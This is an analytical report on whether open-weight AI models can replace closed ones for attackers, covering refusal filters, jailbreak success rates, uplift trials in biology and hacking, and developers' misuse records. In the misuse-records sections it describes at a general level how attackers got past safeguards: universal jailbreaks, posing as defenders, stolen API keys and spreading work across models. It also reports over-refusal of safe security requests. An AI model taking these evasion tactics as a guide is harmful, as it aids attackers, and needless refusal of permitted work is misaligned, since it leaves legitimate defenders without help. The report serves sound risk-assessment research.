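The models might have refused some of the other 5,586 requests themselves, but a filter that blocks a request at once gives the model no chance to refuse. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 863 of 865 refusals were immediate. Still, the result shows what a developer would give up by switching off its filters and relying on refusal training. An open-weight model on an attacker's own machine has only refusal training, and the DeepSeek model in the study refused five times.

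Filters can also act late. Claude Opus 4.8 used an average of 246,873 tokens before it stopped, a tenth of what AISI allows for one attempt at a short hacking task. By then, the user may already have some useful work. Refusal counts don't distinguish late stops from immediate blocks, so they overstate how much help the safeguards prevented.

Refusal rates depend on the kind of task for closed models too. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 100% of the time in one test and never in another. GPT-5.2 refused 100% of the time in the first test and 62% in the second, where 13 of its refusals came after it recognized that it was working in a live production system. A developer could truthfully report either figure for Sonnet 4.5, so a single refusal rate is weak evidence of how a model will respond to a different kind of attack.

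### Effort, repeated attempts and patches

Determined people still get past these layers. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025 and found that attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. The rate had been falling slowly. If every try had the same chance *p* of working, independently of the others, then

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 6.7%

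A safeguard could therefore block more than 93% of attempts and still fail half the time against someone who makes ten. If the company closed the person's account after three attempts, their chance of success would drop to about 19%, so filters and account bans work better together. An attacker with a private copy of an open-weight model can try as often as they like.

Real attempts aren't independent, since a skilled person learns from each failure and a novice may repeat the same mistake ten times. The difference between them is probably larger than the average suggests. These figures are also more than a year old, and the safeguards on newer closed models may be harder to get past.

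Closed models also differ greatly from each other. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one may take an expert, but copying it takes almost no skill, so a jailbreak that spreads online can make a closed model nearly as easy to misuse as an open-weight model until the developer patches it.

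### What strong filters cost legitimate users

Filters that stop attackers also block legitimate work. In *CyberDualEval*, Claude Opus 5.5 complied with only 37.6% of the safe requests under one of the study's settings. It completed 78.1% of those, or about 29% of all the safe requests. Opus 4.8 completed 60.3% of the safe requests it complied with, which suggests that Opus 5.5 is considerably more capable when its safeguards don't block the request.

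The three open-weight models in the study scored between 61.9% and 68.2% on safe requests in the same setting. They also had the highest scores for harmful help, from 59.3% to 63.6%. The open-weight models were often the better choice for defenders too, if they had no special access to a closed model.

This is a real argument for loosening some filters, whether or not open and closed models are at parity. A developer that blocks most safe hacking requests could help many defenders by allowing more of them, but it would also give attackers some additional help, because safe and harmful requests are hard to tell apart. Better filters, or access for security professionals whose identity the developer has checked, might provide much of the same benefit with less risk.

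### Which way the difference points

When the closed model's safeguards are on, the open-weight model is more useful to most attackers because getting harmful help from it takes less effort. The exceptions are attackers who need the closed model's greater ability and can reliably get past its filters. They are likely to be skilled, and they still risk losing their accounts.

Getting harmful help from a closed model takes effort, which now pushes attackers towards open-weight models. A developer that relaxed its safeguards would give up that part of its protection. How much this matters depends on how capable the closed model is without its filters. In CAISI's tests without filters, Opus 4.8 scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. Dropping the filters on either closed model would give attackers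 a model much better at building exploits than the open-weight one they already have.

If the open-weight model truly matched the closed one, the loss would be smaller and would come mostly from novices, who would no longer have to find an altered open-weight model or a host that doesn't check requests.

The loss also depends on how well the safeguards worked in the first place. If a universal jailbreak for a closed model is already circulating, relaxing the model's refusals gives little extra help to anyone who has the jailbreak. Relaxing filters that stop nearly everyone could give attackers much more help.

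## Controlled trials: how much novices gain from AI help

Even a model with no filters may not help a novice much, because the novice still has to ask the right questions, notice when the model is wrong and then do the work. An uplift trial tests this by comparing the share of people who complete a task with a model to the share who complete it without one. The difference estimates *m* − *n* in the earlier formula, which is how much a working model raises someone's chance of success.

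### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people with roughly the skills of the attackers they have in mind, then randomly assign each person to use either the internet alone or the internet plus an AI model. If people chose their own group, the AI group might do better only because more motivated or capable people chose it. The control group gets the internet because an attacker without AI would still have a search engine.

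Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the volunteers attempt a proxy task, which is safe but requires similar skills. The scoring is blinded, meaning that scorers don't know who had AI. This prevents those who expect AI to help from scoring that group more generously.

Keeping AI away from the control group is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that search engines now include AI answers and that participants may consult a chatbot after hours. Either would make the model being tested look less useful than it is. The standard also asks researchers to state what their trial has the statistical power to show, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

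### The trial behind the 1.42 figure

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report cites "1.42x uplift" from a study of 2025 models, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The number comes from a trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.)

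The nonprofit Active Site ran this trial in a Massachusetts laboratory from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant lab techniques. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants got safety training but no lab instruction, and had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

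The 77 people in the AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These models ran without safety filters, so the trial came close to testing closed models with relaxed safeguards. It included no open-weight models, and participants had nothing to set up because the researchers supplied their laptops.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but chance could explain that difference too (*P* = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was statistically significant.

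Nine completions are too few to draw firm conclusions from, so Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled results from all five tasks. They estimated that a novice with AI is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a novice without it. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. They added this analysis after the planned one proved uninformative, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

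thezvi isn't very worried by a number like 1.42 and would worry more about a tenfold speed-up, or about AI enabling people to do things that were previously out of their reach. That is partly right, because 1.42 would add 2.8 percentage points to a novice's 6.6% chance of success but less than one in a million to a one-in-a-million chance. But a small ratio on tasks that some people can already do says little about tasks that nobody in the control group could do.

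The trial could also have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, whose forecasts came to 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and about a one-in-four chance of missing a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* takes the results as some assurance that there was no large effect, which is about as much as the results can support.

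The effect of AI help is slightly clearer from partial progress. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached the step. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Some of this progress might have led to completed tasks if the trial had lasted longer than eight weeks.

### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

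People often explain these results with "tacit knowledge", the skill that comes from practice and is hard to write down. On this view, a chatbot can give someone a procedure but not the practical skill to carry it out.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another cause. With others at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they reviewed the participants' chats and lab notebooks, focusing on the DNA task. In this task, people had to choose which pieces to join, and how, before doing any lab work. A model should be good at this part because it can be done entirely on a computer.

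The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right pieces, but many of them had also ordered extra pieces and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 77 people in the group used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 people who ordered materials had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who spotted the right pieces may also have been more careful in the lab, but it suggests that wrong advice prevented many successes.

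Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The 1.42 figure may therefore be too low for current models, including open-weight ones. Judging by CAISI's rating, GLM-5.2, which novices can now download, is probably better than the models the participants used.

Before that reanalysis, Brent and McKelvey argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, December 2025) that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also report that three 2024 models, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, gave accurate guidance in conversations about a hard virology procedure. They conclude that such models could already guide a motivated person to a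 biological weapon.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) support the argument by separating routine lab skills from expert judgement. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the routine skills, such as handling samples or following a procedure, which people can learn in weeks or months. Learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years.

Active Site's trial supports Brent and McKelvey's view of tacit knowledge. Researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. The trial gives less support to Brent and McKelvey's conclusion about weapons. They checked whether the instructions were accurate but not whether a novice could follow them. In the trial, only 4 of 77 novices using newer models finished the core tasks, even though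 they were given a laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into one project.

A determined attacker might do better than these volunteers, who were paid by the hour and not allowed to study at home. But several moderate obstacles together stopped nearly all the volunteers, and better advice removes only some of those obstacles.

How much the choice of model matters also depends on why novices fail. If most fail because they lack manual skill, it makes little difference which of two good models they use, but if they fail because of wrong advice, a small difference in accuracy that doesn't show up in a benchmark average could determine who succeeds.

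### Larger gains on computer tasks

Novices gain more when the whole task can be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight sets to 57 people with little biology experience, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who could program, each worked under just one of these conditions, usually on a single task.

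AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy with AI was about three and a half times as high as without it. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it scored 5.1%, and experts scored 22.2%. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

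Zhang and colleagues name only closed models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Participants used these and a range of others through a ready-made tool, so they had nothing to install. They could switch between models freely, so the study can't show how much any single one helped.

In one set of tasks, AI made no clear difference: participants scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that the problem was based on, and they suspect this removed AI's advantage. If so, much of the model's value in such tasks comes from finding the right information, and a novice could also find that information using a weaker model with good search.

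Models working alone often score higher than people using them. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%, or about half as much. Two models with the same benchmark score could therefore differ in how much they help their users.

### Developers' own trials

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator: Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial for only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic. It listed none for DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which are known for their open-weight models.

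Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in such trials as notable and say it contributed to stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called those protections precautionary.

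Trials with trained people have also found gains. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial in which PhD-level biologists wrote plans for difficult biology tasks. Plans written with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for plans written with the internet alone, though no plan was fully workable. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Accuracy improved by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but these gains were too small to be statistically significant. People who know a subject may be better at using a model's advice.

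These trials used the developers' own closed models, which participants did not have to set up. They scored written plans, which involve no hands-on work and give participants no chance to discover mistakes by trying things. For that reason, and because the groups were small, the results are not a good guide to how many people would succeed at a real attack.

### Cybersecurity trials

There is less trial evidence on hacking than on biology, and most of it is weak. Hacking should be easier to study, since a practice network is cheap and safe.

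*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes the most relevant study, in which Meta tested the open-weight model Llama 3 405B. Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking systems and half with technical jobs outside security, spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with both the search engine and the model. Meta found no significant uplift from the model. An hour is too short to install a model of that size, so Meta presumably provided a working copy.

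Everyone worked without the model first, so the comparison is hard to interpret. Practice could have raised scores in the second hour, tiredness could have lowered them, and one challenge may have been harder than the other. Randomising the order would have controlled for much of this. The model is also more than two years old and lacked the kind of agent software that now lets models attempt whole attacks.

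Two other studies report benefits for beginners. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a novice used agent software in hacking competitions and found them easier to enter. With only one participant, the software's effect is hard to separate from that person's talent. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports that non-experts detected intrusions better when they worked with a model, but detecting an attack is a different task from carrying one out.

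In hacking, agent software can also do much of the work itself, leaving less for the person to do. A model's own score in AISI's simulated networks may therefore predict a novice's chances of success better than a biology benchmark predicts success in a laboratory.

### Whether a polished product helps more than a bare model

In all the main trials, participants received a model that already worked. The trials therefore didn't measure *a*, the chance that an attacker finds an open-weight model and gets it running, or how the same people would do with a less convenient tool.

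Experts write most benchmark questions, using the correct terms and including the relevant details. Novices often ask poorer questions. They might leave out what they have already tried, or ask about the wrong step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from different years differ in how well they answer such questions, so two models with equal scores on expert questions might differ too. Developers of closed models see far more beginners' questions and may train their products to handle them better. Researchers could check this with fairly little effort by giving the novices' questions from Active Site's trial to an open-weight and a closed model with equal scores and having experts grade the answers.

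Novices also fail to notice wrong answers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 83% of participants with AI tried to verify its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Most closed products can search the web and run calculations, which helps users check answers. A novice using a bare open-weight model has to connect those tools first.

Product polish probably matters less for hands-on skill. Novices can show some AI products a photograph of a dish of cells, while some open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b, read only text. But in Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and those who uploaded more images did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and attackers can use YouTube whichever model they have.

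*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which novices used an AI system that worked by video, voice and text. The system's interface was less refined than those of public products, which worsened some of the problems the researchers had in running the study.

This suggests that a closed product would give a novice somewhat more help than an equally capable bare open-weight model. Hosting the open-weight model well would shrink that advantage, and no trial has measured how large the advantage is.

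### The missing head-to-head trial

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to an open-weight or a closed model with equal benchmark scores. The closest is a small 2024 RAND study in which participants used either one of two chatbots or only the internet to plan an attack. Users of one chatbot scored slightly below the internet-only group and users of the other scored slightly above it, but chance could explain both differences.

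A proper comparison would need many more people. Suppose 30% of novices succeed at a task with the open-weight model and 40% with the closed one. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference (80% power) and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models are really equal (the 5% level). The average success rate is 35%, and the standard formula gives

people per group = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6))² ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 356

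The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Active Site had 77 people in its larger group. Detecting a given relative increase takes more people when success is rare, as it was on that trial's core tasks. Distinguishing a 5% success rate from 7.5% takes about 1,470 people per group, so a trial should use a task that a fair share of novices can finish.

Even a trial of this size can't show that two models are equal, because failing to find a difference doesn't rule one out. The argument from parity depends on ruling it out. If both models truly gave a 35% success rate, a trial with 80% power would need about 390 people per group to show that their rates were within 10 percentage points of each other, and about 1,560 per group to show that they were within 5.

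More than two groups would be useful, because the argument can fail in several places. Everyone would have the internet, and the comparisons might be:

| One group gets | Another group gets | The difference shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | Open-weight model, ready to use | How much the open-weight model helps |
| Open-weight model, ready to use | Closed model without filters | Whether equal scores mean equal help |
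| Open-weight model, ready to use | Both models, ready to use, without filters | Whether two models help more than one |
| Closed model as sold, and freedom to find an open-weight model | Closed model without filters, and the same freedom | What relaxing the safeguards would add |

A developer with money for only two groups should choose the pair in the last row, since that comparison matches the decision it faces. Like real attackers, the people with the guarded model would have to get past its refusals, look for an alternative or give up. The other rows would help explain the result. If relaxing the safeguards made a difference, they would show whether this was because the closed model was better or because the open-weight one was harder to find and set up.

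Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of its senior authors for METR (2026), an AI evaluation nonprofit. That is about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, two groups of 356 would cost around $9 million, but the real figure should be lower because METR says most of the costs are fixed. METR adds that letting participants use another model is straightforward, although comparing models would still require a new group for each one. A cheaper design would use computer tasks and have each person alternate between the models, as some of Zhang and colleagues' participants alternated between AI and the internet.

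Time may be a bigger problem than money. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. If a trial compared an open-weight model with a closed one, both would be out of date by the time the results were published. METR suggests running trials about every six months and using them to check how well benchmarks predict real uplift. One good trial of two equally scored models could likewise check whether equal scores mean equal uplift. The size of any difference would help people interpret the next pair, even if nobody still used the models in the trial.

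## Misuse records: which models attackers use and what developers can see

Unlike participants in a trial, real attackers choose which model they use, and their choices are some evidence of whether an open-weight model can fully replace a closed one. But most of this evidence comes from AI developers and security companies, so it mainly covers attackers whom someone noticed.

### What a developer can do after release

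The developer of a closed model can filter requests, keep logs, close accounts, work out which accounts belong to the same attacker, warn victims and the police, and withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, whoever runs a copy has most of these powers instead.

| Measure | Closed model | Open-weight model on another company's service | Open-weight model on the attacker's own machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
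| Log and scan requests | Developer can | Host can, if it wants to | Nobody can |
| Link accounts to one attacker | Developer can | Host can, among its own customers | There are no accounts |
| Ban users | Developer can | Host can, but the user can go to another host | Nobody can |
| Warn victims and authorities | Developer can | Host can, if it looks | Only someone who finds the attacker's machines or the victim's can |
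| Patch filters | Developer can, for everyone at once | Host can, for its own customers | Nobody can |
| Withdraw the model | Developer can | Host can delete its copy | Nobody can |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which the company traced about 70 seemingly independent news websites to a single account run by a French advertising agency. The agency had used Claude to write or rewrite thousands of political articles, and Anthropic removed the account before the sites had found much of an audience. Social media companies usually notice such an operation once its posts are circulating, whereas Anthropic can sometimes see people planning and writing them.

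Anthropic can't see what happens after an operation goes live, so it needs outside research to find out. Sometimes it also needs outside help to detect an operation. It found a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, whose material was airing daily on the radio, only after investigators tipped it off.

### Attackers who used closed models

Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of the hacking cases give an idea of the range:

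| Who | What they used Claude for | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected Russian state spies | Phishing, stealing email and rebuilding malware whenever a security product detected it | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters | Finding leaked credentials and stealing data | One breach exposed about 200 customers of a software company |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searching for unknown flaws in security products, and break-ins | About 50 organisations targeted |
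| One French-speaking hacktivist | Breaking into political parties, media outlets and their software suppliers | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

In most of these operations, AI agents did much of the work while people chose the targets and decided what to do with the results. Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The hacktivist's campaign supports this conclusion, but the report has no comparison group, and some of the attackers were not novices. One of the two students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

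The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious use of its stronger Fable and Mythos models, apart from one campaign to copy a model's abilities by distillation. This may be because the stronger models have tighter safeguards, because some of them are hard to get access to, or because the attackers who used them were better at hiding. Anthropic chose its cases for being notable, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is on any of its models.

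Other developers' records contain less information. Google Cloud describes attackers who posed as security experts checking a device for flaws, which makes a harmful request look like a defender's. Some also experimented with a public collection of more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports, which gives a model examples to learn from while it works. The collection is an add-on for Claude Code, and Moonshot's tests showed that Claude Code also runs with open-weight models. The best recent evidence about OpenAI comes from a case in which the attacker did most of the work with another company's model.

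### Attackers who used open-weight models

In July 2026, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, reported on an attacker who let an AI agent run much of a hacking campaign. The attacker spoke Chinese and targeted organisations in Asia, according to *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026). The agent mainly used a DeepSeek model for the attack itself.

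In one instance, the agent sampled about 100 servers from a list of 25,209 running a popular automation program, probed 40 of them and found three vulnerable. Forkast, a news site, reports that this took minutes and would have taken a person hundreds of hours. That estimate seems too high, since it implies at least five hours for each server probed, but the agent was clearly much faster than a person.

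The attacker had set up four AI coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests from an account believed to belong to the campaign, and its systems disabled that account before Unit 42 notified the company. The attacker continued the campaign with DeepSeek. This looks like the redirection that defenders of the parity argument describe, although it isn't clear whether the attacker used DeepSeek because of the refusals or preferred it from the start.

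The evidence that Claude also refused is weak. According to Hyrax (2026), the recovered Claude Code history had only ten entries, all of them connection tests, model checks and one request to install software.

The attacker sent requests straight to DeepSeek's own service, Hyrax notes, and didn't download the model's weights. DeepSeek could therefore have logged the requests and closed the account, as OpenAI did. The attacker sent the traffic for Claude and Codex through a third-party proxy, possibly because they feared monitoring by the US companies more than by DeepSeek. But neither US company offers its models in China, so a proxy may have been the only way to reach them. Either way, the attack didn't require open weights, and the difference that mattered was which company ran the service.

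Later reports also point to DeepSeek, with varying strength:

- Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI and using it to write malware. Other changes in those months could also have contributed to the rise.
- Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026) describes a criminal who got round AI safety controls while stealing credentials, copying databases and planning telephone fraud.
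- Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes break-ins run with Cairn, a free agent program.

Unit 42 lists DeepSeek among the topics of both its autumn reports, which is much weaker evidence than the July session logs. The security company Deepwatch describes suspected state-linked attackers who split their work between models to get around the safeguards on Western ones, using DeepSeek's V4-Pro for most of the reasoning. If Deepwatch is right, these attackers used DeepSeek and Western models as complements.

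### What former Boko Haram members said

Interviews can uncover misuse that no developer or security company noticed. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian terrorist group Boko Haram. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. The group used AI to plan attacks, maintain weapons and improve explosives.

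The New York Times also covered the group's use of AI, which Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) summarises as "mostly closed". That description fits the list, but the distinction between open and closed may not have mattered much to the fighters. DeepSeek's chatbot runs on models with public weights, as Meta AI did in 2024, and the fighters used both as ordinary apps. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone in the group downloaded a model.

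According to a former commander cited in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026), outside trainers also taught dozens of members to use chatbots at a workshop in 2023 or 2024. He said that the laptops came with software for hiding their location and that he first saw OpenAI's logo there. If trainers decide which models a group hears about, one well-informed trainer could tell everyone in the room about an open-weight alternative. Attackers' unfamiliarity with open-weight models would then offer much less protection than if each member had to find one alone.

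These choices are old, however. According to ADF Magazine, the former members were last involved in 2024, although the study reports use by the group as late as mid-2025. The open-weight models that now come close to closed ones didn't exist then, so the interviews are weak evidence of what the group would choose today. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorists will keep relying on commercial models and widely available tools, whether open or closed.

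The closed models' safeguards didn't consistently stop the group. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that trained members could work around them, and questions whether they hold against networks with technical support and many accounts. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites a US government test from November in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced workable plans for terrorist attacks. These models' safeguards evidently protect less against conventional attacks than Anthropic's hacking and biology filters might suggest.

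### Why public cases can mislead

The developer of a closed model can find misuse in its own logs. When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, others usually find out only if the attacker makes a mistake or someone seizes a computer. Unit 42 learned the details of the July campaign because the agent had accidentally exposed its own files to the internet.

Invented numbers show how much this can distort the picture. Suppose 400 attackers use AI in a year, and three quarters of them use open-weight models on their own machines:

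| Model | Attackers | Chance that the case becomes public | Public cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Open-weight | 300 | 1% | 3 |

In this example, 25% of attackers use closed models, but 20 of the 23 public cases (87%) involve them. Public cases alone can't reveal this gap, because the same 23 cases could also come from 100 attackers on closed models and 15 on open-weight ones, each with a 20% chance of discovery. Closed models' share of attackers would then be 87%, the same as their share of public cases.

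Trends can mislead in the same way. If better filters drive 50 of the 100 attackers from the closed model to the open-weight one, the expected number of public cases falls about 41%, from 23 to 13.5, even though there are still 400 attackers. The closed model's developer could truthfully report that misuse of its model had halved. If it loosened its refusals and kept its monitoring, attackers might come back and the number of public cases would rise, partly because its logs would now include people it couldn't see before.

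Researchers should not infer attackers' preferences from the number of threat reports about each kind of model. The effort attackers make to get particular models is better evidence, because it depends less on who is monitoring them.

### Why some attackers stay with closed models

Anthropic's report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tricked an AI company's test system into revealing its API keys, then attacked about 30 more AI companies in four days. The criminal's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released yet. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes to it, and all of them failed. The criminal probably wouldn't have made this effort if open-weight models had seemed just as good.

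Price may also favour closed models when attackers use stolen keys. GLM-5.2 is cheaper to run than Claude Opus 4.6, but an attacker with a stolen key pays nothing. The key's owner is billed, and the activity appears under the owner's name. When ShinyHunters affiliates found a victim's AI keys, they switched to using those keys for their own work. The French-speaking hacktivist ran an entire month-long campaign on stolen keys, mixing the requests with those of the real owners. Identity checks do little against this, because they verify the key's owner rather than the person using the key.

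The earlier cost comparison also applies less to criminals who are good at stealing credentials, because an open-weight model's low price matters less to people who don't pay for access.

Anthropic also found a market for cheap access. One group sold discounted "Claude" access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their credentials. The scheme shows that the Claude name attracts buyers. Some buyers may not have been able to tell the difference, but nobody has published how good the substitute was or how soon customers complained. Many of them may also have been ordinary users looking for a bargain. A DW report on terrorists' use of AI mentions people splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, which they probably wouldn't do if they thought the free alternatives were equally good for their purposes.

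Timing explains some of the preference for closed models. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so for most of the period that Anthropic's report covers, attackers had no open-weight model that matched Opus 4.6 even on AISI's short tasks. A report on the following year would better show whether attackers stay with closed models once a comparable open-weight model is available.

Setting up agent software is probably not what holds attackers back. Several of the groups in Anthropic's report used PentAGI, a free AI agent program for hacking, or programs derived from it. The hacktivist's agents also compared findings from different AI models. Attackers who combine models this way can add an open-weight model without giving up the closed one, so they may never switch completely.

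Some skilled criminals probably still find closed models more useful, and many less skilled people probably use whichever chatbot they have heard of. Both would make relaxing a closed model's safeguards more harmful than the parity argument implies. The July campaign suggests that closed models' safeguards mattered less for at least one capable attacker, who carried on with DeepSeek while OpenAI was refusing requests.

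### Whether monitoring works in time

The value of monitoring depends on how soon the developer notices misuse. Some of the break-ins in Anthropic's report took two or three hours from first access to data theft, and one stolen key remained in use for about three weeks. Detection that slow won't protect the first victim, but the developer can still protect later ones and tell earlier ones what they have lost.

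The hacktivist broke into at least 14 organisations in about a month. If the break-ins were evenly spread, banning the attacker after a week would have limited them to about three, and a ban after one day would probably have prevented nearly all of them. But blocking one stolen key would have achieved little by itself, because the attacker had built a tool that switched between keys automatically. To make a ban work, the developer would have had to recognise the same person behind several customers' accounts.

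Blocking a request stops misuse earlier than banning the user afterwards. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* describes a request, blocked by Anthropic's systems, for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The research could have had a legitimate purpose, so this may have been a false alarm, but the block came before the model gave any help. When an attack could kill thousands of people, identifying the attacker from logs afterwards is a poor substitute for blocking the request.

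Monitoring therefore seems most useful against people who attack repeatedly, such as extortion gangs and propaganda firms, and least useful against someone who needs to succeed only once. The case for relaxing refusals while keeping monitoring is stronger for ordinary cybercrime than for biology.

Monitoring may also deter people who never appear in any report and so can't be counted. If it does, its value is greater than one would estimate from the number of bans.

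### Eleven months without biological filters

All this assumes that the safeguards are switched on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that they had been off for some users. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these users were outside workers whom Anthropic pays to talk to its models and rate the answers for use in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms these workers used. About 50,000 people had access, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models.

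The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious requests, so no reviewer saw them. Outside companies had vetted the workers, and many of those companies lacked screening that could stop even the less skilled of the two kinds of attacker Anthropic plans for. Anthropic's February risk report hadn't considered these platforms as a possible source of risk.

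Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could look back. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the workers had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about one for every 111,000 exchanges:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| Workers hired to test the safeguards (red-teaming) | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
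| Everyone else | 62 | All |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a few conversations whose purpose could have been harmless or harmful. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

That is fairly reassuring, but the middle row is a weak point. Red-teamers are paid to ask for dangerous things, so a real attacker among them would look like everyone else. Anthropic writes that an attacker could probably have got hired for such a role. If three of the 378 transcripts came from a real attacker, a random sample of 30 would miss all three about 78% of the time, and a reader who did see one might not recognise it. Reading the other 348 would have been little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

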